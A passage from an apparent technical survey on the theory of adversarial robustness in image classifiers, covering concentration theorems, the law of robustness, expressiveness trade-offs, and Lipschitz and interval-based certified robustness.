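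$$\varepsilon^* = \sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/\mu)}$$

For attack budgets $\varepsilon$ above the critical budget $\varepsilon^*$, robust accuracy is at most $\exp\left(-(\varepsilon - \varepsilon^*)^2 / 2\sigma^2\right)$. With $\sigma = 1$, robust accuracy is at most 13.5% at a budget 2 above the critical one. The critical budget is then 3.0 for an error rate of 1% and 5.3 for one in a million, so here too a more accurate classifier can withstand a larger attack.

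Dohmatob also states a version for the maximum norm, in which the critical shift is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{p}$ for $p$ features. This version fails for some classifiers. Suppose a Gaussian class has 10,000 features with standard deviation 1, and a classifier is wrong only when the first feature is more than 2.33 above its mean, which happens 1% of the time. The stated critical shift is 0.03 per feature, but shifting every feature by 0.1 raises the error only to 1.3%, because only the first feature affects whether the classifier is wrong.

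### Theorems that cover perfect models

Other theorems apply even to a classifier that makes no mistakes, because they count any change of answer as a successful attack. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a smooth generator with Lipschitz constant $L$ produces each image from $d$ independent Gaussian numbers. If a classifier gives each label to at most half of the images, at least 83% of the images lie within $2L$ of one with a different label. After rescaling, a typical image has a size of about $\sqrt{d}$. With $L = 1$, the distance $2L$ is 20% of that size for $d = 100$ but only 2% for $d = 10{,}000$.

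The theorem doesn't assume that the classifier is accurate, only that it doesn't give most images the same label. The same limit applies to an excellent classifier and to one that divides the images by an arbitrary rule. The limit tightens as the number of labels grows. For equally common labels, the formula implies that the median change needed in the latent variables is at most 0.67 with two labels, 0.36 with ten and 0.20 with a thousand. Under this definition, a task with more labels therefore forces more vulnerability, regardless of the model's accuracy.

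Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, replace the generator with a condition on density. Images are points in a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1, and $U$ is the highest density of a class relative to an even spread over the whole cube. If the classifier gives that class's label to at most half of the cube, then the share of the class that is either misclassified or within $\ell_2$ distance $\varepsilon$ of another answer is at least

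$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

This formula uses the corrected exponent from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026). Suppose each of ten classes fills a tenth of the cube evenly, so that $U = 10$. The share is then at least 93% for $\varepsilon = 1$. A change of this size is small in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, where two random points of the cube are typically about 23 apart. The same formula applies in the maximum norm, but its value is below zero at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.031, so it rules nothing out.

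If the classifier in this example is always right, its vulnerability disappears under the error-region definition, as Model A's did.

The number of dimensions does not by itself determine whether an accurate model is vulnerable. Shafahi and colleagues consider MNIST digits enlarged by replacing each pixel with a $b \times b$ block of identical pixels. They prove that the perturbation size at which every possible classifier can be fooled grows by a factor of exactly $b$. The size of the image grows by the same factor, so the fundamental limit is unchanged in relative terms. In their experiments, networks for CIFAR-10 were much easier to fool than networks for MNIST enlarged to nearly the same number of dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference to how the images are spread out.

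### Do real images meet the assumptions?

For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region containing 1% of the images by finding the direction in which the images vary most and putting the errors at one extreme of it. The average distance from an image to this region was 6.59. The average distance to an error was 1.3 for an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, and about 5.0 for an adversarially trained one with an error rate of 1.4%. So no theorem about all classifiers can explain the ordinary network's vulnerability by its error rate alone.

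Fawzi and colleagues compared their limit with trained networks, using a generator with 100 latent variables. On CIFAR-10, the theorem implies that changes of at most 10% of an image's size can fool any classifier on a quarter of the images. Changes of about 0.02% were enough for ordinary networks, and about 0.2% for an adversarially trained network. The theorem guarantees some vulnerability, but much less than they measured. They also point out that the theorem applies to human vision. If small changes cannot fool people, then no smooth generator with very many latent variables can describe natural images, and the theorem's assumption does not hold for those images.

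A more direct test is to search for the region that contains a given share of the images and has the fewest other images nearby. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a way to estimate that minimum from a sample, and proved that the estimate converges to the true value as the sample grows. They used it to estimate the highest robustness that any classifier could have on several image datasets. According to *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), these estimates were far above what the best adversarially trained networks achieved, so concentration explains only a small part of those networks' vulnerability. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes a later method that gave even higher estimates for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

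*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. (Confusingly, the paper calls such a class "concentrated"; Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call it "localised".) This condition is not sufficient on its own, but a robust classifier does exist if the small regions of different classes are also far enough apart.

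Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated these volumes for photographs of seeds, photographs of food and computer-generated pictures. They fitted a box around the images of each class and wrote its volume as $e^{-\lambda d}$. For the seeds, the average $\lambda$ rose from 0.80 at $32 \times 32$ pixels to 2.91 at $96 \times 96$. Such a small volume makes the density $U$ enormous, so even at the lower resolution, Shafahi and colleagues' inequality rules nothing out unless the attacker shifts a typical pixel by about half its full range.

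However, the boxes may be too small. The seed dataset has only 300 photographs per class, so the researchers had to add about 100 altered copies of each photograph to calculate a volume. They acknowledge that these copies are not a representative sample of the class.

Small volume also does not stop the other theorems from applying. The two concentric spheres have no volume in 500-dimensional space, and a robust classifier exists for them, but any model that misclassifies 1% of the inner sphere is vulnerable. The vulnerability of an image model that makes such errors depends on how the images are spread within their small region, which the volume of a box does not measure.

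In the same study, attacks needed less change per pixel as resolution increased. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, including adversarially trained ones, at resolutions from $64 \times 64$ to $400 \times 400$. For the most robust network at each resolution, the mean squared change per pixel needed for a 90% success rate fell by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for the generated pictures. But the largest images have 39 times as many pixels as the smallest, and the required change measured by $\ell_2$ distance grew by factors of about 2.6 and 1.3, though less than the size of the images did.

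The networks for larger images were typically more accurate on unattacked images, so accuracy and vulnerability per pixel rose together with resolution. None of the theorems above predicts this correlation for these images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether it comes from the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks.

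## Are more expressive model classes less robust?

Adding functions to a model class cannot make its most robust member any worse, because that member is still in the class. If every function in $\mathcal{F}$ also belongs to $\mathcal{G}$, then

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{G}} \mathrm{err}_\varepsilon(f) \le \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \mathrm{err}_\varepsilon(f)$$

The inequality still holds if we consider only models that meet a minimum accuracy. So a more expressive class can reduce robustness only if training selects a less robust model from it. A less expressive class may contain no model that is both accurate and robust.

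### A task on which every linear classifier is vulnerable

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs a task with this problem. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each of $n$ features independently equals $y$ with probability 51% and $-y$ otherwise. The attacker can shift every feature by up to $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

Suppose a linear classifier adds up $n = 40{,}000$ features and predicts the sign of the total. The total has mean $800y$ and standard deviation 200, so the classifier is wrong on about 3 inputs in 100,000. Random shifts of up to 0.5 per feature raise this to only about 6 in 100,000. But an attacker who shifts every feature by 0.5 in the same direction can move the total by 20,000, so the robust error is practically 100%.

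Different weights do not solve the problem. A feature with weight $w_i$ adds at most $0.02|w_i|$ to the margin on average, and the attacker can subtract $0.5|w_i|$. The average margin under attack is therefore at most $-0.48\sum_i|w_i|$, and the classifier is right only when chance fluctuations make up the deficit. Nakkiran's proof limits how often this can happen. With these numbers, it implies that every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 11%. (Nakkiran gives the average contribution as 0.01 instead of 0.02, which hardly affects the result.)

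Classifiers that add up only some of the features show the price of accuracy:

| Features used | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% |
| 5 | 48% | 80% |
| 101 | 42% | over 99.9% |
| 40,000 | 0.003% | nearly 100% |

For all classifiers of this kind, Nakkiran proves that

$$V \ge 1 - (1 - C)^\gamma$$

where $C$ is accuracy, $V$ is robust error and $\gamma$ is a positive constant that does not depend on $n$. The bound rises with accuracy, so this is a true trade-off.

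The trade-off disappears in a slightly richer class. Suppose a classifier rounds each feature to $-1$ or $1$, whichever is nearer, and then adds them up. A shift of 0.5 or less cannot push a feature past the halfway point, so the attack has no effect and the robust error is 0.003%, the same as the standard error. In the data of Tsipras and colleagues, no function could combine high accuracy with high robustness, whereas here only the linear functions fail. Nakkiran suggests that the trade-off seen in practice may likewise come from the structure of current classifiers.

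A second construction shows that robustness can require far more computation than rounding. The input contains $n$ random bits, $z$, and the label is $g(z)$, where no reasonably fast program can compute $g$ noticeably better than by guessing. The input also contains a number that is $\varepsilon$ if the label is 1 and 0 otherwise. Without an attack, a classifier that reads this number is always right. An attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can change the number to $\varepsilon/2$ whatever the label is, and then the classifier has to compute $g$. A classifier with no robust error exists, but it needs time exponential in $n$, and any much faster classifier is wrong about half the time under attack.

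Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to appear in nature, and proposes as a more realistic case a $g$ that is hard only for neural networks of some limited size. The constructions prove that some tasks require a more expressive model class for robustness than for accuracy, but they do not show that recognising photographs is one of them.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a more general result, in which expressiveness is the number of parameters, $p$. They consider models that output a number and have to fit $n$ training examples with $d$-dimensional inputs. Fitting noisy labels forces a Lipschitz constant of order

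$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

so a model with more parameters can be smoother. The theorem has several assumptions:

- The examples are independent draws from one distribution, with labels between $-1$ and $1$.
- The labels are noisy, meaning that the average variance of the label for a given input, $\sigma^2$, is above zero.
- The model fits some of this noise. Its mean squared error on the training data is at most $\sigma^2 - \tau$, for some $\tau > 0$.
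- The parameters lie in a region of diameter $W$, and changing them by some distance changes the output by at most $J$ times that distance.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry. For any function with Lipschitz constant $L$, the probability of a value at least $t$ from the function's mean is at most $2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}$, where $c$ is a constant. A mixture of such distributions also qualifies if $n$ is large enough for the number of components.
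- The dimension $d$ is at least a constant times $cL^2\sigma^2/\tau^2$. (Bubeck and Sellke can drop this condition at the cost of a factor of $\sigma$ in the bound.)

Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere satisfy isoperimetry when scaled so that inputs have a length of about 1. Under these assumptions, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the training data, every model in the class that fits this well satisfies

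$$L \ge \frac{\tau}{\sigma\sqrt{C_2 c}}\,\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p\,\ln(1 + 60WJ/\tau) + \ln(4/\delta)}}$$

where $C_2$ is a fixed constant.

The proof bounds the probability that a single function, chosen before the data are seen, fits random labels of $-1$ and $1$. A perfect fit requires the value 1 at about half of the inputs and $-1$ at the rest. But isoperimetry keeps the function's values close to their mean, and the mean is at least 1 away from one of the two labels. The function therefore produces that label with probability at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. The probability that it does so at all of the roughly $n/2$ inputs with that label is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$, ignoring constants in the exponent.

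The probability that at least one function in a class of $N$ fits is at most the sum of the individual bounds, $Ne^{-nd/L^2}$. A class with $p$ bounded parameters contains infinitely many functions, but a fine grid of about $e^p$ parameter settings approximates all of them, ignoring logarithms in the exponent. A fit is therefore unlikely unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, or equivalently, $L$ is at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$. When the fit is only approximate, the same reasoning applies to the correlation between the function's values and the label noise.

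MNIST has $n = 60{,}000$ training images of $d = 784$ pixels, so $nd$ is about 47 million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives:

| Parameters | Lipschitz constant required |
|---|---|
| 60,000 (one per image) | 28 |
| $10^6$ | 6.9 |
| $4.7 \times 10^7$ | 1.0 |

The figures in the table show how the requirement scales, but they neglect constants and so are not guarantees for data of this size. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) proves a version of the law with explicit constants, which are not optimised. With a million parameters, Gaussian inputs and the most favourable values for everything else, its lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is less than 0.007. This is vacuous, because fitting labels of $-1$ and $1$ at two inputs about 1.4 apart already requires a constant of about 1.4.

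### Necessary for a smooth fit, but not sufficient for robustness

About $nd$ parameters are enough for a smooth fit. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost certainly at least 1 apart, so a function can fit the data with a separate bump at each training input. Each bump has the height of the label and falls to zero at a distance of 1. Storing the inputs and labels takes $n(d+1)$ parameters, and the Lipschitz constant stays bounded however large $n$ and $d$ are. With fewer parameters, Bubeck and Sellke project the inputs onto $p/n$ dimensions and then use the same construction. This gives a Lipschitz constant of order $\sqrt{nd/p}$, which matches the rate in the law's lower bound.

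But this function is useless on new inputs. A new random point is typically about 1.4 from every training input, so it lies outside all the bumps and the function returns 0. A model can therefore have enough parameters, fit its training data perfectly and be smooth, but still fail to generalize.

The law also does not apply to models that stop training before they fit the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which early stopping helped. A large Lipschitz constant does not show that attacks usually succeed, because it measures only the function's steepest slope. A function can fit the data with a squared slope that is exponentially small on average. Peter describes a 2026 result by von Berg and colleagues that measures vulnerability more directly. For a classifier that fits $n$ examples and comes from a finite class of $e^p$ functions, with $p \ge n$, the average distance to the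 decision boundary is at most of order $p/(n\sqrt{d})$. This limit also rises as the class grows.

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with MNIST experiments by Madry and colleagues, a comparison they called "highly speculative". In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters, and reached 95% at about 3 million. If the images effectively vary in only 15 to 150 dimensions rather than 784, the law predicts that 1 to 10 million parameters are necessary. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke predicted 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks researchers had trained for robustness had 0.1 to 1 billion. They suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet simply because networks were too small.

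The ImageNet figure depends heavily on the effective dimension, which they took to be a couple of orders of magnitude below the 200,000 numbers in an image. They also cite an estimate of about 40, which, with 14 million images, would lower the prediction to about 0.6 billion parameters. Some of those networks already had that many. The comparison with MNIST is also loose, because the experiments measured robust accuracy on new images under maximum-norm attacks, while the law concerns training error and $\ell_2$ smoothness.

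### Two-layer networks and later extensions

The law began as a conjecture in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, 2020). It states that any network with a single hidden layer of $k$ neurons that fits $n$ random labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least order $\sqrt{n/k}$. Such a network has $p \approx kd$ parameters for $d$-dimensional inputs, so this is the same rate as $\sqrt{nd/p}$. About $n/d$ neurons are enough to fit the labels, but a smooth fit would need about $n$. For data the size of MNIST, these figures are about 77 and 60,000 neurons.

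They proved the conjecture in special cases, such as when $n$ is about equal to $d$. They also showed that $n$ neurons are enough to fit every label with a Lipschitz constant of at most 10, using a network in which each neuron responds to one training input and is zero at all the others.

Bubeck and Sellke's theorem did not settle the conjecture, which allows weights of any size. Some limit on the parameters is generally needed, because their number measures expressiveness only when their size is limited. A class with only one parameter can include close approximations to every smooth function if the parameter is an index into an enormous list of them. Bubeck and Sellke built a three-layer network of this kind, with one adjustable parameter and a very complicated activation function, that violates the law.

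*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the two-layer conjecture for ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations, up to a logarithmic factor. Each ReLU neuron creates a kink in the function along a flat surface. At a typical point on that surface, every other neuron is locally linear, so none can cancel the kink. A function with Lipschitz constant $L$ can change slope by at most $2L$, which limits each neuron's contribution even when the original weights are huge. The argument does not extend directly to smooth activations, for which the conjecture remains open in general.

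Other extensions weaken the assumptions about the data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), by Wu, Huang and Zhang, covers any distribution on a bounded region, but the lower bound falls to order $\sqrt{n/p}$. The paper also proves a bound of order $n^{1/d}$ that does not depend on the number of parameters. For MNIST with a million parameters, the two bounds are 0.24 and 1.01, ignoring constants, so neither rules out much. Peter shows that the original rate still holds for inputs with heavier tails and for inputs that form a Markov chain, where each input depends on the previous one, but these versions need more training data for a given number of parameters.

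The law still applies after a trained network is shrunk. If all but $s$ of its parameters are zero, Bubeck and Sellke's bound depends on $s$ times a logarithm of the original number of parameters, so the smaller network loses nearly all the benefit of the larger one's size.

### Robustness on new inputs can require enormous networks

A model that is robust on its training data may still be vulnerable on other data. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, prove that robustness on the whole distribution can require a much larger network than robustness on the training data. Suppose the training data contain $n$ examples of dimension $d$, and the classes are at least $2r$ apart. A ReLU network with about $nd$ parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, can then classify every training example correctly under any attack of size below $r/2$. Robustness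 on the whole distribution may require a number of parameters exponential in $d$, even if the classes are well separated and a linear classifier is perfectly accurate.

The construction is easiest to see in two dimensions with $r = 0.1$. Five inputs stand in a row at horizontal positions 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Each has an arbitrary label, and its height is slightly above 1/2 for one label and slightly below for the other. A horizontal line at 1/2 separates the classes perfectly. But an attacker can move every input to a height of exactly 1/2, which leaves the horizontal position as the only clue to the label. Neighbouring inputs are 0.2 apart, so an attack of size below 0.1 cannot make one look like another. A robust classifier therefore exists, but it has to store the label for each position.

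In $d$ dimensions there are $5^{d-1}$ positions, which is about two million for $d = 10$ and more than $10^{547}$ for $d = 784$. If networks of some size could handle every possible labelling, their VC dimension would be at least the number of positions. The VC dimension of ReLU networks grows only polynomially with their number of parameters, so the networks need exponentially many parameters. Li and colleagues extend the argument to networks that may fail on a small constant share of inputs, and to any models whose VC dimension grows polynomially with their size. They prove a minimum size of order $5^{(d-1)/6}$, which is still about $10^{91}$ for $d = 784$.

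This theorem weakens Yang and colleagues' case for blaming training methods, because a network of practical size may be unable to represent their nearest-class classifier. Li and colleagues conjecture that this limitation explains why adversarially trained networks can be almost perfectly robust on CIFAR-10 training images but much less robust on new ones.

The theorem doesn't establish that conjecture, because it concerns the worst labelling, and most labellings of the grid have no pattern. If all inputs on the left had one label and all inputs on the right had the other, a single threshold between them would be robust. Li and colleagues also show that if the data lie on a suitably regular $k$-dimensional surface, a network of size roughly exponential in $k$ is enough, although in the worst case the size must still grow exponentially in $k$. They cite an estimate that handwritten digits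 need only about 10 dimensions.

### When extra parameters hurt

A more expressive model class can lead to a less robust model if the training rule chooses poorly among the additional models it allows. Suppose the correct label is the sign of one feature that is always $-1$ or $1$. A linear model with a single weight, trained on one example, learns the weight 1, and an attacker must shift the feature by 1 to reach the decision boundary.

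Now suppose the model also has 100 irrelevant features, each randomly $-0.1$ or $0.1$, and training selects the weights with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm that fit the example exactly. The useful feature gets a weight of $0.5$, and each irrelevant one gets a weight of $0.05$ or $-0.05$. On a new input, the irrelevant features typically change the score by only about $0.05$, while the useful one contributes $0.5$, so the model is still almost always right. But the absolute values of the weights now add up to $5.5$, so an attacker who can shift every feature can typically change the prediction by shifting each one by only about $0.5/5.5 \approx 0.09$. The original model, with zero weight on the irrelevant features, is still in the class, but the training rule does not select it.

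*The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (2022), by Hassani and Javanmard, studies random-features regression, in which the first layer of a two-layer network stays random and training adjusts only the second. It derives an exact formula for the robust error after adversarial training, in the limit where the numbers of examples, input dimensions and parameters grow in proportion. The formula shows that having many more parameters than examples can make the model less robust on new inputs. This is consistent with the law of robustness, which concerns the smoothest possible fit to the training data rather than the robust error of a particular trained model.

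Peter reports that Bombari and colleagues (2023) found random-features models to be non-robust at every size, by the study's measure of sensitivity. The study also found that the neural tangent kernel, a linear approximation to a trained network, could achieve the smoothness that the law allows once $p$ reached about $nd$. Two model classes with the same number of parameters can therefore differ in robustness.

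For ordinary networks, the effect of size depends on its shape and on the random values from which training starts. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, study how much a network's output changes on average under a small random perturbation. They mostly consider "lazy" training, in which the parameters barely move from their starting values. For a ReLU network with $D$ layers of $m$ neurons, $d$ inputs and $o$ outputs, and a common choice of starting values called He initialisation, their upper bound on this sensitivity is proportional to

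$$\sqrt{\frac{D^3 m}{d}}\;e^{-m/D^3} + \sqrt{\frac{o}{d}}$$

The first term increases with width $m$ until $m = D^3/2$, which is 500 neurons per layer in a ten-layer network, and then shrinks towards zero. In experiments on MNIST using networks with 2 to 10 layers and up to 16,384 neurons per layer, sensitivity also rose with width and then fell.

Earlier studies derived upper bounds on sensitivity that grow in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the network's width, and concluded that width harms robustness. But an upper bound can grow with width even if sensitivity doesn't, and the bound of Zhu and colleagues levels off for very wide networks.

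Depth can raise or lower the bound, depending on how the weights are initialised. Under He initialisation, the bound increases with the number of layers. LeCun initialisation starts with smaller weights, which multiplies the He bound by $(1/\sqrt{2})^{D-2}$, or 1/16 for ten layers. Some of this gain may be illusory, because smaller weights also shrink the margins. Zhu and colleagues add that very deep networks are hard to train from these starting values.

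Their results describe average sensitivity to random changes, which can be far lower than sensitivity to changes an attacker chooses, as it was for Nakkiran's linear classifier.

The table lists the direction in which each theorem points.

| Result | Models covered | Measure of expressiveness | Effect of more expressiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakkiran, 51% features | Linear classifiers, with or without rounding | Whether the class includes rounding | Makes an accurate and robust model possible |
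| Nakkiran, hard function | All algorithms | Running time | Robustness needs exponentially more than accuracy |
| Bubeck and Sellke | Models with bounded parameters that fit noisy labels | Number of parameters $p$ | Minimum Lipschitz constant falls as $\sqrt{nd/p}$ |
| Shmalo | Two-layer piecewise-linear networks with any weights | Number of neurons $k$ | Minimum Lipschitz constant falls as $\sqrt{n/k}$, up to a logarithm |
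| Li and colleagues | ReLU networks and others with polynomial VC dimension | Number of parameters | Some separated data need exponentially many for low robust error |
| *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* | Adversarially trained random-features regression | Parameters relative to examples | Can raise robust error |
| Zhu and colleagues | ReLU networks under lazy training | Width and depth | Bound on average sensitivity rises, then falls with width; the effect of depth depends on initialisation |

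## What expressiveness is lost when robustness is guaranteed?

The law of robustness limits how smooth the models in a given class can be. A designer can instead admit only models that come with a proof of robustness, and then ask which functions those models can still represent. A function may be excluded by the robustness requirement itself or only by the method of proof.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

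A certified radius is a distance within which a proof rules out any change of answer. For a classifier with a single score, it is $|f(x)|/L$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant. For several classes, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, state the radius as

$$r = \frac{c}{L} \times \text{margin}$$

Here the margin is the gap between the two highest scores, and $c$ is $1/2$ for the maximum norm and $\sqrt{2}/2$ for the $\ell_2$ norm.

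Suppose a network with $L = 3$ gives a photograph a score of 2.0 for "cat" and 0.8 for "dog", the second-highest score. In the maximum norm, a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can lower the cat score and raise the dog score by at most $3\varepsilon$ each. The gap of 1.2 cannot close until $6\varepsilon = 1.2$, so the certified radius is 0.2. If $L = 3$ in the $\ell_2$ norm instead, the radius is 0.28.

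Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that such a certificate takes only one run of the network. But it requires a known value of $L$, and computing the exact constant of an ordinary network is NP-hard. Designers therefore usually build the network from layers whose constants are each at most 1. The whole network's constant is at most the product of these, so it is also at most 1.

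### Steep functions and complicated boundaries

The output of a 1-Lipschitz function cannot change by more than its input does. If the function is 0 at 0, it is at most 0.1 at 0.1, where $3x$ is 0.3, so it cannot approximate $3x$ well. This limit matters for a model that has to predict a number.

The Lipschitz constraint matters much less for a classifier, as Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss*. Dividing all of a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing any decision, so its accuracy and robust error stay the same. They also prove that a 1-Lipschitz function can produce any boundary, however intricate, between two classes separated by a gap. One such function is the signed distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. It is 1-Lipschitz because moving an input changes its distance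 to the boundary by at most the length of the move. Its certified radius is exactly the distance an attacker must move the input to change the decision.

A 1-Lipschitz network reached 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels. This does not contradict the law of robustness, which concerns fitting the labels as numbers, whereas a classifier only has to give the assigned label the highest score.

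Limiting $L$ therefore guarantees little until the designer also demands a margin. A certified radius of $\varepsilon$ at every ordinary input is possible only if the classes are at least $2\varepsilon$ apart. On such data, this function makes the same decisions as Yang and colleagues' nearest-class classifier:

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[d_-(x) - d_+(x)\right]$$

where $d_+$ and $d_-$ are the distances from $x$ to the nearest ordinary input of each class. The function is 1-Lipschitz, and at a positive input $d_+ = 0$ and $d_- \ge 2\varepsilon$, so the score is at least $\varepsilon$. For separated classes, then, a guarantee need not cost any accuracy if the designer can use every 1-Lipschitz function.

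Béthune and colleagues blame the poor reputation of 1-Lipschitz networks partly on the training loss. The usual loss for a score $f(x)$ and label $y = \pm 1$ is $\ln(1 + e^{-\tau y f(x)})$, where the temperature $\tau$ is normally 1. Suppose the classes are 0.2 apart. A perfect 1-Lipschitz classifier may have scores of only $\pm 0.1$ and a loss of 0.64, hardly better than the 0.69 of a model that always outputs zero. With $\tau = 100$, the same classifier has a loss of 0.00005. After adjusting settings such as $\tau$, Béthune and colleagues reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small 1-Lipschitz network.

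A low temperature instead favours a high average certificate, where the certificates of wrong answers count as negative. Suppose 20 inputs lie on a line, with six negative inputs at 0, five positive at 1, four negative at 2 and five positive at 3. The function $x - 0.5$ has an average certificate of 0.6, the highest possible, but misclassifies the four inputs at 2. The signed distance to boundaries at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 classifies every input correctly, with an average certificate of 0.5. Béthune and colleagues prove that the classifier with the highest average can be wrong almost half the time, even when the classes do not overlap.

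### Why sorting works better than ReLU

A network made of 1-Lipschitz layers may represent only part of the rich class of 1-Lipschitz functions. For example, a ReLU network can compute the absolute value as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The first layer turns $x$ into the pair $(x, -x)$, which multiplies lengths by $\sqrt{2}$, and the final addition can multiply them by $\sqrt{2}$ again. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is therefore 2, although the absolute value's own constant is 1. If the designer shrinks the weights until each layer's constant is 1, the network outputs only $|x|/2$.

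*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proves that no other arrangement of such layers avoids this problem. A network's gradient is a product of contributions from its layers, and a layer with constant 1 can shorten the gradient but never lengthen it. A function with slope 1 or $-1$ almost everywhere therefore needs layers that never shorten it. A ReLU that outputs zero blocks its part of the gradient, so every neuron that matters has to stay active, which makes the network linear. The theorem also covers other increasing activations that act on one number at a time, when the weights satisfy an $\ell_2$ limit.

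Their alternative, GroupSort, sorts small groups of numbers, which preserves the length of the gradient because sorting only rearranges them. To compute $|x|$, the network can form the pair $(x, -x)/\sqrt{2}$, sort it into $(-|x|, |x|)/\sqrt{2}$, subtract the first number from the second, and divide by $\sqrt{2}$. Every layer now has Lipschitz constant 1, and the output is exactly $|x|$. Anil and colleagues prove that GroupSort networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function as closely as desired when the weights are bounded in the maximum norm. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) adds upper bounds on the depth and size these networks need.

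For a classifier, the failure of ReLU affects the certificate more than the decisions. The scores $|x| - 0.5$ and $(|x| - 0.5)/2$ have the same sign everywhere, so an attacker must move an input equally far to change either answer, but the second score certifies only half that distance. In *ExLipBaB* (2026), unconstrained ReLU networks trained to compute $|x|$ mostly had true Lipschitz constants very close to 1, but multiplying the layers' constants overestimated them by almost 200% on average.

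The gap can grow with the input dimension $d$. Zhang and colleagues consider inputs made of $d$ zeros and ones. Any two different inputs are 1 apart in the maximum norm, so some 1-Lipschitz classifier has a certified radius of $1/2$ on all of them. They prove that networks of norm-limited layers with one-number activations cannot certify a radius above $1/(2d)$ on some datasets labelled by simple logical rules, such as OR, which outputs 1 if at least one entry is 1. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, the limit is about 0.0006.

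A single linear layer shows where $1/(2d)$ comes from. Its weights may add up to at most 1, so $d$ equal weights can be at most $1/d$ each. Switching on one input then raises the score by at most $1/d$, and a threshold halfway between the two scores leaves a margin of at most $1/(2d)$ on each side. Adding layers or using other activations that take a single number as input cannot improve this margin.

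The theorem limits certified robustness, not actual robustness. An unrestricted ReLU network can compute the largest of its inputs exactly, and thresholding that maximum at $1/2$ gives OR with a true robust radius of $1/2$. Shrinking the weights and biases of every layer to satisfy the norm limit leaves all the network's decisions unchanged, but makes its scores so small that the certified radius is almost zero.

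Sorting pairs of numbers removes the limit only in deep networks. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with this design, some logical rules need a depth proportional to $d$. Another design uses neurons that measure the maximum-norm distance from the input to a stored point, and two layers of these can represent every logical rule. One neuron is enough for OR, because the input's distance from the all-zero point equals its largest coordinate.

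### What interval arithmetic can prove

Interval arithmetic, also called interval bound propagation (IBP), can certify an answer without a Lipschitz constant. It replaces each input number with the range an attacker can reach and calculates a range for every later number. If the final range lies entirely on the correct side of the decision threshold, the method certifies the answer. The method is sound, meaning that the calculated range includes every possible output, but it does not track how numbers depend on each other. For $x$ between 0 and 1, it gives $x - x$ a range from $-1$ to 1, although the true value is always 0.

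Take three points, $-2$, 0 and 2, where only the middle one has a positive label. The network

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

is positive exactly when $|x| < 1$, so it withstands every shift smaller than 1. At the middle point, a shift of up to $r$ gives each ReLU a range from 0 to $r$, and the calculated output goes from $1 - 2r$ to 1. The proof therefore fails from $r = 0.5$ onwards, because the method allows both ReLUs to be large at once.

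Now let $\mathrm{clip}(z)$ be $z$ limited to the range from 0 to 1, which takes two ReLUs. The network

$$g(x) = \mathrm{clip}(5x + 5.5) + \mathrm{clip}(5.5 - 5x) - 1.5$$

is also positive exactly when $|x| < 1$. Interval arithmetic certifies it at all three points for every radius below 0.95. The two networks make the same decision on every input, so they have the same accuracy and the same robust error, and only their certified radii differ.

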